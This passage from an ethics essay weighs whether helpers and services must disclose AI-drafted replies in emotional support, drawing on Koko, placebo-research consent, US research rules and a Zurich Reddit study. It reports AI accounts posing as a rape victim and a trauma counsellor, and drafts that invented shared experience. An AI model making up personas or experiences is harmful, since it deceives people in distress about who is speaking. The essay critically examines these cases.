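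Another reply is that people can't choose AI help they don't know about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked with either an AI or a human partner, and its title states the main finding. If the advantage of AI support depends on choosing it, a hidden AI draft loses that advantage. A defender can answer that people who don't know about the AI won't feel it was forced on them. That is plausible, but it makes the benefit depend entirely on their never finding out.

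The argument is based on the comfort people feel at the time and does not account for what happens if they later learn the truth. Secrecy may not last, since clients sometimes suspect AI even in conversations without it, a pattern *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines at the Indian hotline. A volunteer who uses AI once may well keep it secret, but a service that sends thousands of drafts has a policy that a volunteer may mention, a reporter may ask about, or the founder may tweet about, as happened at Koko. The benefit argument therefore works better as an excuse for a single undisclosed message than as a reason for a service not to disclose.

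### The helper as author

Defenders of the tool argument say that helpers have always borrowed words, and that a message with borrowed words is still the helper's own. Their argument doesn't depend on keeping the borrowing secret. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) describes crisis counsellors who learn stock phrases such as "wanted to check in" for texters who stop replying. Nobody expects counsellors to tell texters that these phrases come from a template.

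The Dutch trial offers a closer comparison, because its tool's suggestions came from other counsellors' chats. If a counsellor finds a sentence that helped somebody last year, decides that it suits the person now typing, and sends it, few people would call that deceptive. A defender of AI drafts asks why a sentence from a language model should be different if the counsellor has judged it just as carefully.

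On this view, the helper is the author of a message because they decide that it is right for this person and answer for it if it does harm. Participants in the *PeerPen* study reasoned similarly. They cared how much of the text the AI supplied, but also whether they had supplied the intention behind the message and kept the final say. A volunteer who thinks "she needs to hear that this wasn't her fault", and then accepts a better phrasing of it, has done both.

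A helper who takes responsibility for a message also takes responsibility for its claims. Some participants in the HAILEY trial complained that the suggestions were worded as if the helper had been through the same troubles as the person they were answering. Such a claim can be false even when the helper is considered the message's author.

The comparison with templates has a weakness too. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, an interview study of young adults with suicidal thoughts, participants disliked conversations that felt robotic or too general. They objected to poor replies, not secrecy, so this does not refute the tool argument. But it does show that recipients care whether someone has shaped the words for them, and when AI help is undisclosed, they have to trust that someone has.

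### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

The most developed argument for allowing undisclosed use of AI as a tool comes from medicine. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2025), Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, concludes that clinicians have no duty to disclose this use. Hatherley calls the opposing view the "disclosure thesis" and answers four arguments for it.

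Hatherley disputes the argument that patients should be told about medical AI because it can make errors and can work worse for some ethnic groups. He replies that advocates of disclosure exaggerate some of the dangers, and that clinicians don't have to announce their own biases. He argues that if a system is too risky, clinicians should give it a smaller role or stop using it, since telling the patient does not make it safer.

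One argument for disclosure is that patients may have a right to refuse care that involves AI, and they cannot exercise that right unless they know AI is involved. Hatherley criticizes a version that bases the right on patients' rational worries about where AI may lead society. He objects that patients have rational worries about many medical practices, including the way insurers manage care, but have no general right to refuse them all. Honoring the right might also require hospitals to keep a second set of equipment without machine learning.

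**Materiality.** Information is material if it is relevant enough to a patient's decision that consent requires disclosing it. Hatherley borrows a reply from legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who compares AI advice to other influences that doctors don't mention, such as "vague memories from a medical school lecture". Hatherley adds that patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor is gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He also finds no evidence that patients avoid doctors who use algorithms, and he doubts that a reasonable patient would, since people often distrust algorithms irrationally.

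One argument for disclosure is that AI can undermine patients' autonomy, because a system may have built-in values, such as favoring a longer life over a more comfortable one, and may not be able to explain its advice. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that a clinician can still discuss the options with the patient. Telling the patient that AI was used would not explain its recommendation.

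Finally, he warns that disclosure could harm patients. A hospital or developer might treat it as proof that they had done their duty, and so escape blame for a bad system.

### From diagnosis to comfort

Hatherley's warning about blame applies here almost unchanged. A label does not make a dangerous reply to a suicidal person safer, and a service should not be able to answer a complaint by pointing to the label. Emily Bender's question about who is accountable for a harmful suggestion at Koko remains whether or not anyone discloses the AI.

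Cohen's comparison also applies when AI helps the helper understand the client. One counsellor at the Indian hotline said the copilot had flagged the absence of a client's husband, which changed the counsellor's whole perspective. A supervisor might have pointed out the same thing. If the counsellor then wrote the reply, the AI's output was one influence among many, like the half-remembered lecture.

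The comparison fails when AI supplies the sympathy itself. A patient with a shadow on a lung scan wants the right diagnosis, and a doctor who uses software to reach it has met that need. Someone who writes to a volunteer at night may want a person's attention, and the volunteer's reply is their only evidence of it. Hatherley limits his case to systems that inform clinicians, excluding those that deliver treatment, such as surgical robots. In counselling by text, the words are a large part of the treatment, so an AI whose drafts a helper sends almost unchanged resembles the systems he excludes.

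His reply about preferences weakens for the same reason. A doctor's sexuality doesn't affect the care a patient receives, but whether a person composed a message bears on whether the recipient got the attention they think they got. Wanting a human is also not a mistake about accuracy, as distrusting a reliable diagnostic tool might be. And aversion to people who use AI does exist in counselling, as the student who said she would leave such a counsellor shows, though her case doesn't show how common it is.

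The objection about cost applies only partly here. A helper doesn't need a second scanner to write without AI, so a service could offer human-written replies to people who ask for them, though those people would probably wait longer. If AI becomes part of every keyboard and messaging app, human-written replies will be harder to offer and Hatherley's objection will become stronger.

Even where his reasoning succeeds, his conclusion is modest. He asks whether clinicians do wrong by staying silent and leaves aside whether telling patients would be wiser or better. A service could accept his whole argument and still decide to tell people.

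### When the helper barely edits

The tool argument weakens as the human does less, and the Indian hotline provides rare data on how much counsellors do. Pham and colleagues began with 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors who used the copilot. They excluded 70.5% because the counsellor had rejected the draft or barely changed it, which left 27,778 drafts that counsellors had substantially edited. The figures do not separate rejected drafts from barely changed ones, so the share of messages sent nearly verbatim is unknown. It could be large, since counsellors frequently accepted the suggestions.

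The edits were mostly cuts. Counsellors removed a question from more than half of the edited drafts and expressions of empathy from about a third. They added empathy to only about 7%. Much of the empathy in the messages clients read must therefore have come from the model, even when counsellors had edited them.

Cutting text from a draft still takes judgement, and a counsellor can read a draft carefully and find nothing to change, so the number of edits is only a rough guide to attention. But counsellors themselves are unsure that approval makes the words their own. Of the 20 whom the researchers interviewed, 18 raised worries about authenticity, and one said, "They're still not my sentences". Another valued the copilot because "it shifts the emotional load from a counselor to AI". That is a humane reason to use it in exhausting work, but it complicates the tool argument, because a client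 may suppose that the counsellor is carrying that load.

A tool's design can keep the helper more involved. The Dutch researchers disabled copy and paste so that counsellors would rephrase suggestions, but counsellors still copied 15 of the 53 usable ones. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review of studies on empathy in patient care, proposes that clinicians write first and let AI refine the tone as an "empathic enhancer". The reply then starts with the clinician's judgement, but the AI adds the warmth, the part recipients are most likely to credit to a person.

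These safeguards slow down replies. A helper who must write first, or retype every suggestion, loses some of the speed that the benefit argument relies on. The fastest drafts are also the ones the helper has the weakest claim to have written, so a service that cites both arguments for not disclosing AI help has to trade one off against the other.

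## The case for consent in advance without marking each message

A service could tell people, before they write anything, that an AI drafts some of its replies. People who accept would then receive every reply unmarked, and people who object could ask for replies written only by humans. Defenders of this middle position agree that recipients are entitled to choose whether AI takes part, but also that a label may spoil a kind message just when someone needs it. They therefore put the disclosure at the start, before the recipient has confided in anyone.

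Expectant parents may ask a sonographer not to reveal the baby's sex. The sonographer then withholds a fact without deceiving them, because they know the fact exists and chose not to hear it. A recipient who agrees to unmarked replies is in much the same position, because they know that an AI may have drafted any message they receive and would rather not be told each time.

### Authorised deception in placebo research

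Placebo researchers have thought hard about this kind of agreement, because many of their experiments work only if participants believe something false. In the "balanced placebo design", researchers tell some participants they will receive a drug and others they will receive a placebo, then give the drug to some people in each group and the placebo to the rest. Comparing the four groups separates the drug's chemical effect from the effect of expecting it, but the design requires researchers to lie to two of the groups.

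Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argued that explaining the lie afterwards does not put things right. Someone who pays for damage they caused has still infringed the other person's rights, and a debriefing comes too late for the participant to refuse. Their alternative is **authorised deception**. Before people decide whether to take part, researchers tell them that some of what they hear will be misleading, without revealing which part. The model consent form warns that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". It adds that an independent ethics committee has found its account of the major risks and benefits accurate, and it promises an explanation at the end. (US research rules now include a version of the idea in one of their exemptions.)

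A participant may end up with the same false belief with or without the warning, for example that a sugar pill is a painkiller. But one who heard the warning could have walked away, and has knowingly accepted that some of their beliefs about the study may be wrong. Miller and colleagues concede that this falls short of fully informed consent, but defend it as compatible with the spirit of informed consent because it lets people decide whether they are willing to be misled.

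People who consent in advance to unmarked replies agree to less than participants in a placebo study do. The placebo researcher makes a false statement about a particular pill, while a service that has given an honest notice need not say anything false about any reply. It only declines to point out which ones an AI drafted. A recipient who remembers the notice does not know who wrote a given message, but is not mistaken about it. But people forget. Someone who accepted the notice in March and reads a tender reply in June may assume that a person wrote it, especially if the service keeps promising "real people".

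### From the laboratory to a helping relationship

Miller and colleagues argued that deception that would be fraudulent in medical practice is not necessarily unethical in research, where the investigator is not acting as the participants' clinician. They were much less comfortable when the researcher already treated the participants, as in a pain experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome whose own gastroenterologist misinformed them about the drugs. Their argument therefore offers little support to a therapist who wants a client's permission to hide AI drafts. The objection is weaker for a volunteer on a peer-support app, who has not treated the recipient.

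Authorised concealment, which Miller later developed with Luana Colloca, is a closer model for care. *The Nocebo Effect* explains the problem it addresses, which is that telling patients a drug can cause headaches can give some of them headaches. The doctor can explain this and offer not to list mild, passing side effects, but must disclose serious ones whatever the patient prefers.

If a label really does make a message less comforting, it resembles the headache warning. A recipient could reasonably agree not to be told which replies began as AI drafts. Under the same limit, a service could not use that agreement to hide that helpers send drafts unread, or that an outside company receives everything the recipient types.

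But patients do not readily give up information. *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients' Need for Information About Antidepressants* found that most patients wanted to hear about every possible side effect, and accepted less information only after learning about the nocebo effect. In *Placebos in primary care*, a study of British family doctors and patients, most discussion groups either rejected withholding information about side effects or could not reach a majority view. All but one group rejected deceptive placebo pills. The patient groups that accepted some withholding talked about a trusted doctor who knew them well, and an anonymous stranger on Discord cannot have that relationship with the person they are supporting.

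These studies concern drugs, so they can only suggest how people would feel about comforting messages. But they give a service reason to explain why it leaves replies unmarked, rather than assume that recipients would prefer it that way.

### Does a warning spoil the effect?

If people know that someone may mislead them, they may become wary and stop benefiting. Miller and colleagues describe two early tests of this worry. In one, researchers threatened psychology students with electric shocks that never came. Students who had heard that a few experiments use deception were as anxious as those who had not, judging by their own reports, pulse and breathing. In the other, half of 68 students read beforehand that they might be "purposefully misinformed" about a jury's verdict, and the warning did not change how they assigned responsibility for a rape. Psychology students often expect tricks,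 though, so the unwarned groups may have been suspicious too.

*Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (Martin and Katz, 2010) tested the model wording in an experiment on pain. The researchers told 40 adults that they were studying a new anaesthetic cream called Alevocaine, which was really a moisturiser. Half also read and heard the statement that the investigators had misdescribed parts of the study. The researchers then applied painful heat to each person's forearm and secretly lowered the temperature under the "anaesthetic" so that it seemed to work. In the final test, they applied the same heat to the Alevocaine patch and a patch with an ordinary cream.

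Both groups felt less pain under the fake anaesthetic, by an average of 1.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for people who had read the warning and 1.40 for those who had not. Chance could easily explain the gap between the groups (p = 0.57). Nobody refused to take part after reading the warning, and nobody withdrew their data afterwards.

The trial was too small to show that the warning doesn't reduce relief. With 20 people in each group and widely varying ratings, the data are compatible with the warning removing more than half of the relief or increasing it.

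The participants' preferences are also hard to interpret. Of the 20 people who received the warning, 19 said they were glad of it, although six of them had no strong preference. Seven said they would have felt angry, cheated or let down without it. But 17 of the 20 who received no warning did not wish they had, and none reported those feelings. Martin and Katz suggest that some may have played down their reactions in front of the experimenter who had just deceived them. They also caution that healthy students may mind deception less than patients who depend on the person deceiving them.

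Of the participants who received the warning, 85% wondered which parts of the study were untrue. This did no measurable harm in a pain laboratory, but someone reading "I'm so sorry you're going through this" might be more distracted by wondering whether a person wrote it.

### Placebos given openly

An "open-label" placebo involves no deception, because patients know that the pill, spray or injection contains no active drug. In *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025) combined 60 randomised trials with a total of 4,648 participants. People given open-label placebos did better than the comparison groups by 0.35 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect was larger in patients with a diagnosed condition (0.47) than in healthy people (0.29).

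The benefit appeared in self-reports (0.39), but the effect on objective measures, such as physiological readings or behaviour, was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. *A systematic review and meta analysis of open label placebo effects* (Borg, Gedin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in chronic muscle and joint pain. Patients reported somewhat less pain (0.46, on evidence the reviewers graded as low in certainty) but did no better on tests of physical function. One trial that followed back-pain patients for three years found no lasting difference.

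Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reported in *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* that three months of open placebos did not reduce headache days, although patients felt less disabled by pain and rated their quality of life higher. Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge (2026) ran a trial more relevant to emotional support, described in *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress*. In 134 students facing oral exams, they found lower distress and less of the stress hormone cortisol in hair after four weeks of open placebos.

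Comfort is something people report about themselves, so the weak results on objective measures matter less here than they would for a drug. But the self-reports may be biased, because participants knew whether they were receiving the treatment and may have wanted to say that it helped. Fendel and colleagues judged only two of the 60 trials to be at low risk of bias.

Most of these trials compared an open placebo with no treatment or a waiting list, so they do not show how well open placebos work compared with deceptive ones. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Deception is not necessary for the placebo effect, finds new study* describes a trial in irritable bowel syndrome that compared the two more directly. Over six weeks, symptoms improved more in patients taking open placebos than in those taking no pills. The open placebos did about as well as placebos given double-blind, where neither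 patients nor staff know who is getting the real treatment.

This evidence poses a problem for the middle position, because patients who take an open placebo know that it is a placebo. An open placebo is therefore more like a labelled message than an unmarked one sent under a general notice. If full openness reduced comfort as little as it seems to reduce the placebo effect, a service would have little reason to leave its messages unmarked.

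### Why a message may not behave like a pill

Someone who knows a pill is inert can still honestly expect it to help. In most open-placebo trials, the researchers explain that placebo effects are powerful and that the body can respond automatically. Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 in trials with such an explanation and 0.11 in trials without one, though the difference could be due to chance. Borg and colleagues quote Ted Kaptchuk, who ran a pioneering open-placebo trial, as saying that placebo effects are "primarily elicited by what you do", and only secondarily, if at all, by what you think. On his account, the routine of taking a capsule twice a day produces most of the effect.

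Recipients do little with a message except interpret it. If Perry is right that a message comforts people partly because they believe someone spent time on them, knowing that an AI wrote it directly undermines that belief. An honest service can say that the words are good and that a helper checked them, but if nobody gave the reply much thought, it cannot truthfully say that someone did.

Patients in open-placebo trials also usually meet a real person who explains the treatment and asks how they are. Some of their relief may come from that attention, which undisclosed AI involvement may leave out. The trials suggest that false beliefs are less necessary for feeling better than people once thought, but a service can't use these results to estimate how much comfort a recipient would lose.

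### Koko's sign-up notice as a test

If Koko had dropped its note on each reply, consent would have depended entirely on the explanation that Morris says Koko gave at sign-up, and that would have been a weak basis for it.

Users may have learned that a language model might write their replies, or only that a bot would be involved somewhere. The feature ran for a few days, so people who had joined earlier could have learned about it from the sign-up explanation only if Koko updated it and showed it to them again.

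There is also no public evidence of how many people read it. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that Morris also held that specific consent was unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement. But accepting an agreement to open an account does not show that someone considered whether a machine should answer them.

Koko gave recipients no way to ask for human-written replies only. After telling their story, they could choose only between an AI-assisted reply and no reply. For someone with nowhere else to turn, leaving Koko meant losing the help.

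Many of Koko's users were also young. A fifteen-year-old can understand that a computer helped to write a message, but might not turn down the only help they feel able to ask for, even if they disliked the idea. According to a news report reproduced on downes.ca, a separate Koko study used an algorithm to pick out people using crisis-related language on platforms such as Tumblr and send them to Koko. They saw a privacy policy and terms of service, which covered research use of their data, and then a chatbot asked what they were struggling with. Someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to read terms of service closely, so clicking past them is poor evidence of agreement.

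### What valid advance consent would require

A better notice might read: "An AI program drafts about half of the replies here. A volunteer reads each one before sending it. We don't mark the AI-drafted replies, because we think a label can distract from what a reply says. You can choose replies written only by people, though they may take longer. If you ask whether AI helped with a reply, we will tell you."

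The notice has to appear on its own screen before the recipient writes anything, and again whenever the service changes how it uses AI. An occasional reminder would help people who have forgotten what they accepted.

Advance consent also has to be specific. Miller and colleagues criticised a drug study whose consent form said only that some information "may be inaccurate", when the design required the researchers to lie to some participants. "We may use AI to improve our service" is a similar understatement if most replies begin as AI drafts. Agreeing to unmarked drafts does not cover invented experience, such as "I lost my dad too" from a volunteer whose father is alive.

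Recipients must be able to refuse AI involvement without losing help. A ten-minute wait for a human-written reply may be reasonable, but a three-day wait would make refusal meaningless. A service might worry that too many people will refuse. Miller and colleagues answered a similar worry about recruitment. They argued that if a warning drives people away, those people did not want to be deceived, which casts doubt on deceiving them without warning.

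Finally, anyone who asks about a reply must get a truthful answer. The parents who didn't want to know the baby's sex can change their minds, and the sonographer may not lie to them if they ask. To answer truthfully, the service must record which replies an AI drafted, because the volunteer who sent one may have left. Research participants are debriefed without having to ask, so a closer equivalent to debriefing would be a page where recipients can look back at old replies and see what part AI played in each.

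Even a notice that meets all these conditions would not produce valid consent from someone too distressed to understand it. The service would have to decide for them. Giving them human-written replies until they can choose for themselves assumes the least about their wishes, but there may be no staff available to write those replies at night.

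## What research rules say about deceiving people in distress

Morris called Koko's GPT-3 test "exempt", a term from the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people who take part in research. One of his several reasons, Edwards reported, was that he did not plan to publish the results. Checking his claim means asking whether the regulation applied to Koko, and then whether the test would have met its conditions.

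### Who has to follow the Common Rule

The Common Rule, the first part of 45 CFR 46 (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*), applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. A university psychologist with a federal grant has to follow it, but a private service that pays for its own test usually does not. Edwards first wrote that US law forbids research on people without their consent unless an IRB waives the requirement, then corrected the story because the regulation covers only federal research. Gizmodo made a similar correction and remarked that if you are a private company offering support outside a formal medical setting, you "can basically do whatever you want to your customers". That goes too far, since the Common Rule leaves state and local laws on research in place.

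If no federal agency funded or regulated Koko's test, Morris was right that Koko did not need an IRB's approval. But "exempt" was the wrong word, because exempt research belongs to one of eight listed categories, most of them low-risk, and Koko's test was outside the regulation. Calling the test exempt suggests that it met a standard that nobody had to apply.

His point about publication is weaker. The regulation defines research as "a systematic investigation" designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge useful beyond the case studied. Publishing is evidence of that aim but not part of the definition. Morris called the test an experiment, compared the ratings of two kinds of message, calculated a significance level and announced the result to the public. But companies constantly compare two versions of a feature to decide which to keep, and Koko dropped this one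 within days. The test could defensibly be classed as research or as product testing. Under the regulation, service programmes may include research, so being a "product feature" does not settle the matter.

If a federally funded university had run the same test, the recipients would have been human subjects, because the researchers would have changed the messages they received and studied their ratings. The helpers would have been subjects too, because the researchers would have given them a new tool and measured how fast they replied. Morris's "opt-in" defence covers adult helpers fairly well, so the recipients are the harder case.

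### Would the test have been exempt?

Only one of the eight categories plausibly fits. It covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having people play an online game or solve puzzles with noise in the background. SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health department, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that these studies are low-risk and people agree to them beforehand, so IRB review would add little protection.

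Whether Koko's test meets the conditions depends partly on which account of it is true. Most critics believed that recipients did not know AI was involved, but in Morris's corrected account, Koko explained the AI's role at sign-up and put a note on each AI-assisted reply.

| Condition | If Koko told recipients | If Koko did not |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects are adults | Fails for any minor | Fails for any minor |
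| Researchers collect written or spoken responses, or recordings | Met, by the ratings | Met, by the ratings |
| Records do not identify people, or meet an alternative privacy condition | Probably met | Probably met |
| Subjects agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection | Unclear without the wording of the notice | Fails |
| The intervention is brief, harmless and unlikely to do lasting damage | Disputed | Disputed |
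| Researchers have no reason to expect offence or embarrassment | Probably met | Doubtful |
| Any deception about the research is authorised beforehand | Probably met, if Koko also said it was a test | Fails |

The first condition weakens Morris's claim the most, because it applies whichever account is true. New Scientist reported that, according to Koko's website, most of the two million people who had used its services were adolescents. That figure covers years of use and may include 18- and 19-year-olds, so we can't tell from it how many minors took part in October 2022. But a university would have had to exclude minors to use this exemption, and Morris did not mention an age limit in his defence.

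The exemption also requires prior agreement to the intervention itself, so the general consent to use the service that Morris relied on is not enough. Whether adult recipients agreed to the AI's part depends on how the sign-up explanation was worded, which is unknown.

The deception clause would have ruled out the exemption if Koko had told recipients nothing. It allows deception only when people know beforehand that they will be "unaware of or misled" about the nature or purposes of the research, an approach that placebo researchers proposed as authorised deception. Silence would have counted as deception because Koko had promised "real people", and nobody had agreed to be left unaware.

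The word "harmless" is harder to apply to these messages. The people reading them were in distress, and some may have been in danger, even though a kind message of a few sentences looks as benign as a puzzle and a helper had the chance to read it first. Koko also had reason to expect objections from anyone who found out, because its own 2018 research had shown that people responded less favourably to messages attributed to a machine.

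So the claim of exemption could hold only for adults who received a clear explanation beforehand and whose problems were not severe. It fails for minors even if they received that explanation, and for everybody if Koko told them nothing.

### Could a review board have waived consent?

Research that is not exempt can still go ahead without informed consent if an IRB agrees to waive it. The IRB has to find, and document, that the study meets all of these conditions:

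- it involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- researchers will give subjects further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Koko's defenders can reasonably argue that its AI drafts posed minimal risk, because the alternative was advice from an untrained stranger. When a reporter asked Koko's users about an uncommunicative partner, one of them answered, "Just tell him he sucks." A volunteer who approved a GPT-3 draft might well have done less harm.

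The argument is weaker for someone who is suicidal. Torous told Gizmodo that peer supporters on services like Koko do not get the training that makes peer support effective, and that adding AI makes the problem worse. He also thought ChatGPT could give inappropriate advice. An untrained volunteer may not notice when a fluent reply is dangerous. Grohol doubted that Morris had measured harm, and high ratings don't measure it, since people may like a reply that does them no good. An IRB could plausibly have found minimal risk if Koko had kept AI drafts away from posts about suicide and self-harm, as the HAILEY study on TalkLife did.

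Koko would have had more trouble showing that asking for consent was impracticable. If the corrected account is true, Koko told people about the AI and the test still went ahead, so it would have needed a waiver only for the missing parts of formal consent, such as a statement that this was research. If Koko told people nothing, it could have asked for their consent in advance to receiving AI-drafted replies without labels, which would have preserved the comparison between AI-assisted and human replies. Some people would have refused, but the study could still have gone ahead with fewer participants.

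The condition about identifiable information raises little difficulty, since Morris said that Koko collected none. The effect on rights and welfare differs between the two accounts. If recipients had read about the AI beforehand, they kept some control over who answered them. If they had not been told, they lost that control, and a defender would have to argue that the messages' benefit outweighed the loss, even though the condition protects people's rights as well as their welfare.

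If recipients had seen an accurate note on each reply, Koko would have owed them little further explanation. If it had told them nothing, the Twitter thread would not have been an adequate way to inform them, because it was written for the public two months after the test. Koko could not grant itself a waiver, whatever an IRB might have decided.

### What the psychologists' code adds

The American Psychological Association (APA) applies its ethics code only to psychologists' scientific, educational and professional work, so the code does not bind a company as such. It is still a useful standard because it deals with deception directly. Grohol noted that Koko's advisory board included Matthew Nock, a Harvard psychologist, and doubted that Koko had consulted the board before the test.

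Under Standard 8.07, reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, psychologists may use deception only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or "severe emotional distress". They must explain any deception to participants as early as feasible.

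If Koko told recipients about the AI, the standard hardly applies, though a note so cryptic that people misunderstood it could still mislead them. If Koko did not tell them, its test fails the first part of the standard. The question had some value, since quicker and kinder replies might help many people, but Koko could have studied it honestly by using the note, asking for consent in advance, or asking volunteers to rate both kinds of reply to invented posts.

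The bar on severe distress covers only distress that the research causes. Koko's recipients were already unhappy, and the messages were meant to comfort them. A researcher could therefore argue that the bar does not apply, because nobody expects a sympathetic reply to cause severe distress. But learning that AI was involved might cause it, at least for someone who had told a stranger about abuse and treasured the answer. A researcher who foresees that reaction should treat it as part of the study's expected harm. This seems the better reading, although the standard does not mention distress at being deceived.

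The APA's 1982 principle, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle E*, required investigators to look for alternatives that avoided "concealment or deception", while the current standard mentions only deception. Under the 1982 wording, researchers who did not disclose AI involvement in replies would have had to look for alternatives even if nobody had said anything false.

### Koko's crisis trial of 2022

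*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised test that Koko ran in August and September 2022, shortly before the GPT-3 feature. The researchers included Morris and Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who sat on Koko's advisory board.

Koko's software searched platforms including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram for more than a thousand keywords, from "depression" to "sewer-slide", a spelling people use to get past filters for the word suicide. When users posted one of these keywords, the software sent them to Koko's chatbot without warning. The study enrolled 374 people aged 18 to 25 whose answers suggested they were at risk. Koko randomly assigned them to receive either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute online exercise.

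The exercise began by asking users to promise to check their notifications the next day. Anyone who refused saw the message "That's ok. We still love you. Here's a cat!" The exercise then asked people why they were upset, how they might cope and whom they could talk to. It ended with a safety plan to save as a screenshot, along with details of a hotline.

Ten minutes later, people who had done the exercise reported a greater fall in hopelessness than those who had received only the hotline number. They were also more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources they were given. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it relies on self-reports and the researchers measured hopelessness so soon.

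Koko relied on participants' acceptance of its terms of service and did not separately ask them to join an experiment. Under the Common Rule, consent must begin with a short account of the key information, and people must have a chance to discuss it. Accepting the terms, which also gave Koko a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use whatever people wrote, did not meet those requirements.

Stony Brook's IRB decided that the project was "not human subjects research". Schleider explained that nobody at the university had recruited participants, interacted with them or collected data, and that her team had only analysed de-identified data from an evaluation Koko had already planned. The decision follows the regulation's definitions, which generally do not count someone as a researcher's subject if the researcher neither interacts with them nor handles information that identifies them. Koko did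 interact with the participants but had no IRB, so splitting the work this way meant that no board had to examine the part that affected people at risk.

Morris argued that separate consent in the middle of a crisis "would churn out a ton of people" and cut them off from help. He also noted that platforms typically offer only a hotline number, which is what the control group received, so no participant was meant to get less than the usual help. That is a good defence of the comparison, but it does not explain why Koko couldn't have given everyone the number first and then invited them to take part.

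Caplan called the study "completely, horribly unethical" and objected to unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute criticised the lack of protection after the ten-minute follow-up, and warned that the demographic details Koko had collected could identify people. John Draper, a former director of the US suicide lifeline, was more positive because participants had felt more hopeful.

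This trial is mainly a warning about consent, because an experiment on people at risk was published even though no board had reviewed how they were recruited. Hidden authorship was a lesser problem, since the exercise was plainly a set of prepared screens and few people would believe that somebody had written "We still love you" for them personally.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich, by contrast, had an ethics review but used much more deception. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Over four months, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there without users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. The accounts used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor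 who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

This experiment tested persuasion rather than comfort, but it still bears on emotional support. People have a reason to trust what they read when it seems to come from a counsellor's experience, and someone who had survived abuse might have answered that account candidly.

Willison quotes a planning document that forbade "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona and share details of its past experiences. This distinction in the AI's prompt was strange because a reader would take the invented experiences as facts.

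Melanie Nyfeler, a spokeswoman for the university, told Ho (2025) that the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project the year before. The project's stated subject was whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion, and the Reddit work was one of its four studies. Nyfeler said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. The researchers acknowledged that the forum's rules did not allow the bots, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify "disobeying the rules".

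When the forum's moderators complained, the university at first replied that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected that description and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. She pointed to the anger on the forum as evidence of harm. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, a 2025 interview in Horizons, objected more specifically that people do not share traumatic events in everyday life, so the trauma-therapist persona alone would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. The Common Rule uses the same comparison with daily life.

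The Horizons interview also recommended asking the community's authorities for consent, as researchers do before working in a school. Reddit's moderators are volunteers who enforce rules that members know about, and they could have refused on members' behalf. Koko had made a similar mistake. Grohol recalls that in January 2017 it released its bot on two Reddit forums without warning and met with anger. Moderators' permission does not replace the consent of a person in distress, but asking for it would at least have shown the Zurich team that the community objected.

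After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit suspended the accounts, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the company was issuing "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The team decided not to publish. A review board's involvement does not guarantee that participants will be treated honestly. The Zurich committee reviewed the project, but its advice did not stop the team.

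### What debriefing can repair

Researchers who deceive people are expected to tell them the truth afterwards. Under the APA's requirements, reprinted in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, participants should hear about the deception preferably when their part ends, and no later than the end of data collection, and they may withdraw their data. Psychologists who delay or withhold information for humane reasons must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm.

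Debriefing works best when the lie was unpleasant. Someone who has been waiting for an electric shock is relieved to learn that no shock was ever coming. But someone comforted by a message they thought a person wrote may lose some of that comfort when they learn that an AI wrote it.

A careful debriefing can limit that loss by explaining which reply involved AI and whether a person read it before it was sent. If a volunteer chose the draft because it seemed right, the recipient deserves to know that too. Researchers can also offer to delete the data, and can make sure someone is available to talk. Brigham Young University's IRB guidance, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, makes investigators responsible for monitoring participants in distress and responding to them.

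Debriefing still comes too late for people to refuse to take part, and it cannot undo what they confided to a system they would have avoided had they known it was AI. It may also come at a bad time, so a short delay can be right. For example, someone who posted about suicide last night should not necessarily learn this morning that the kind stranger who replied was a language model.

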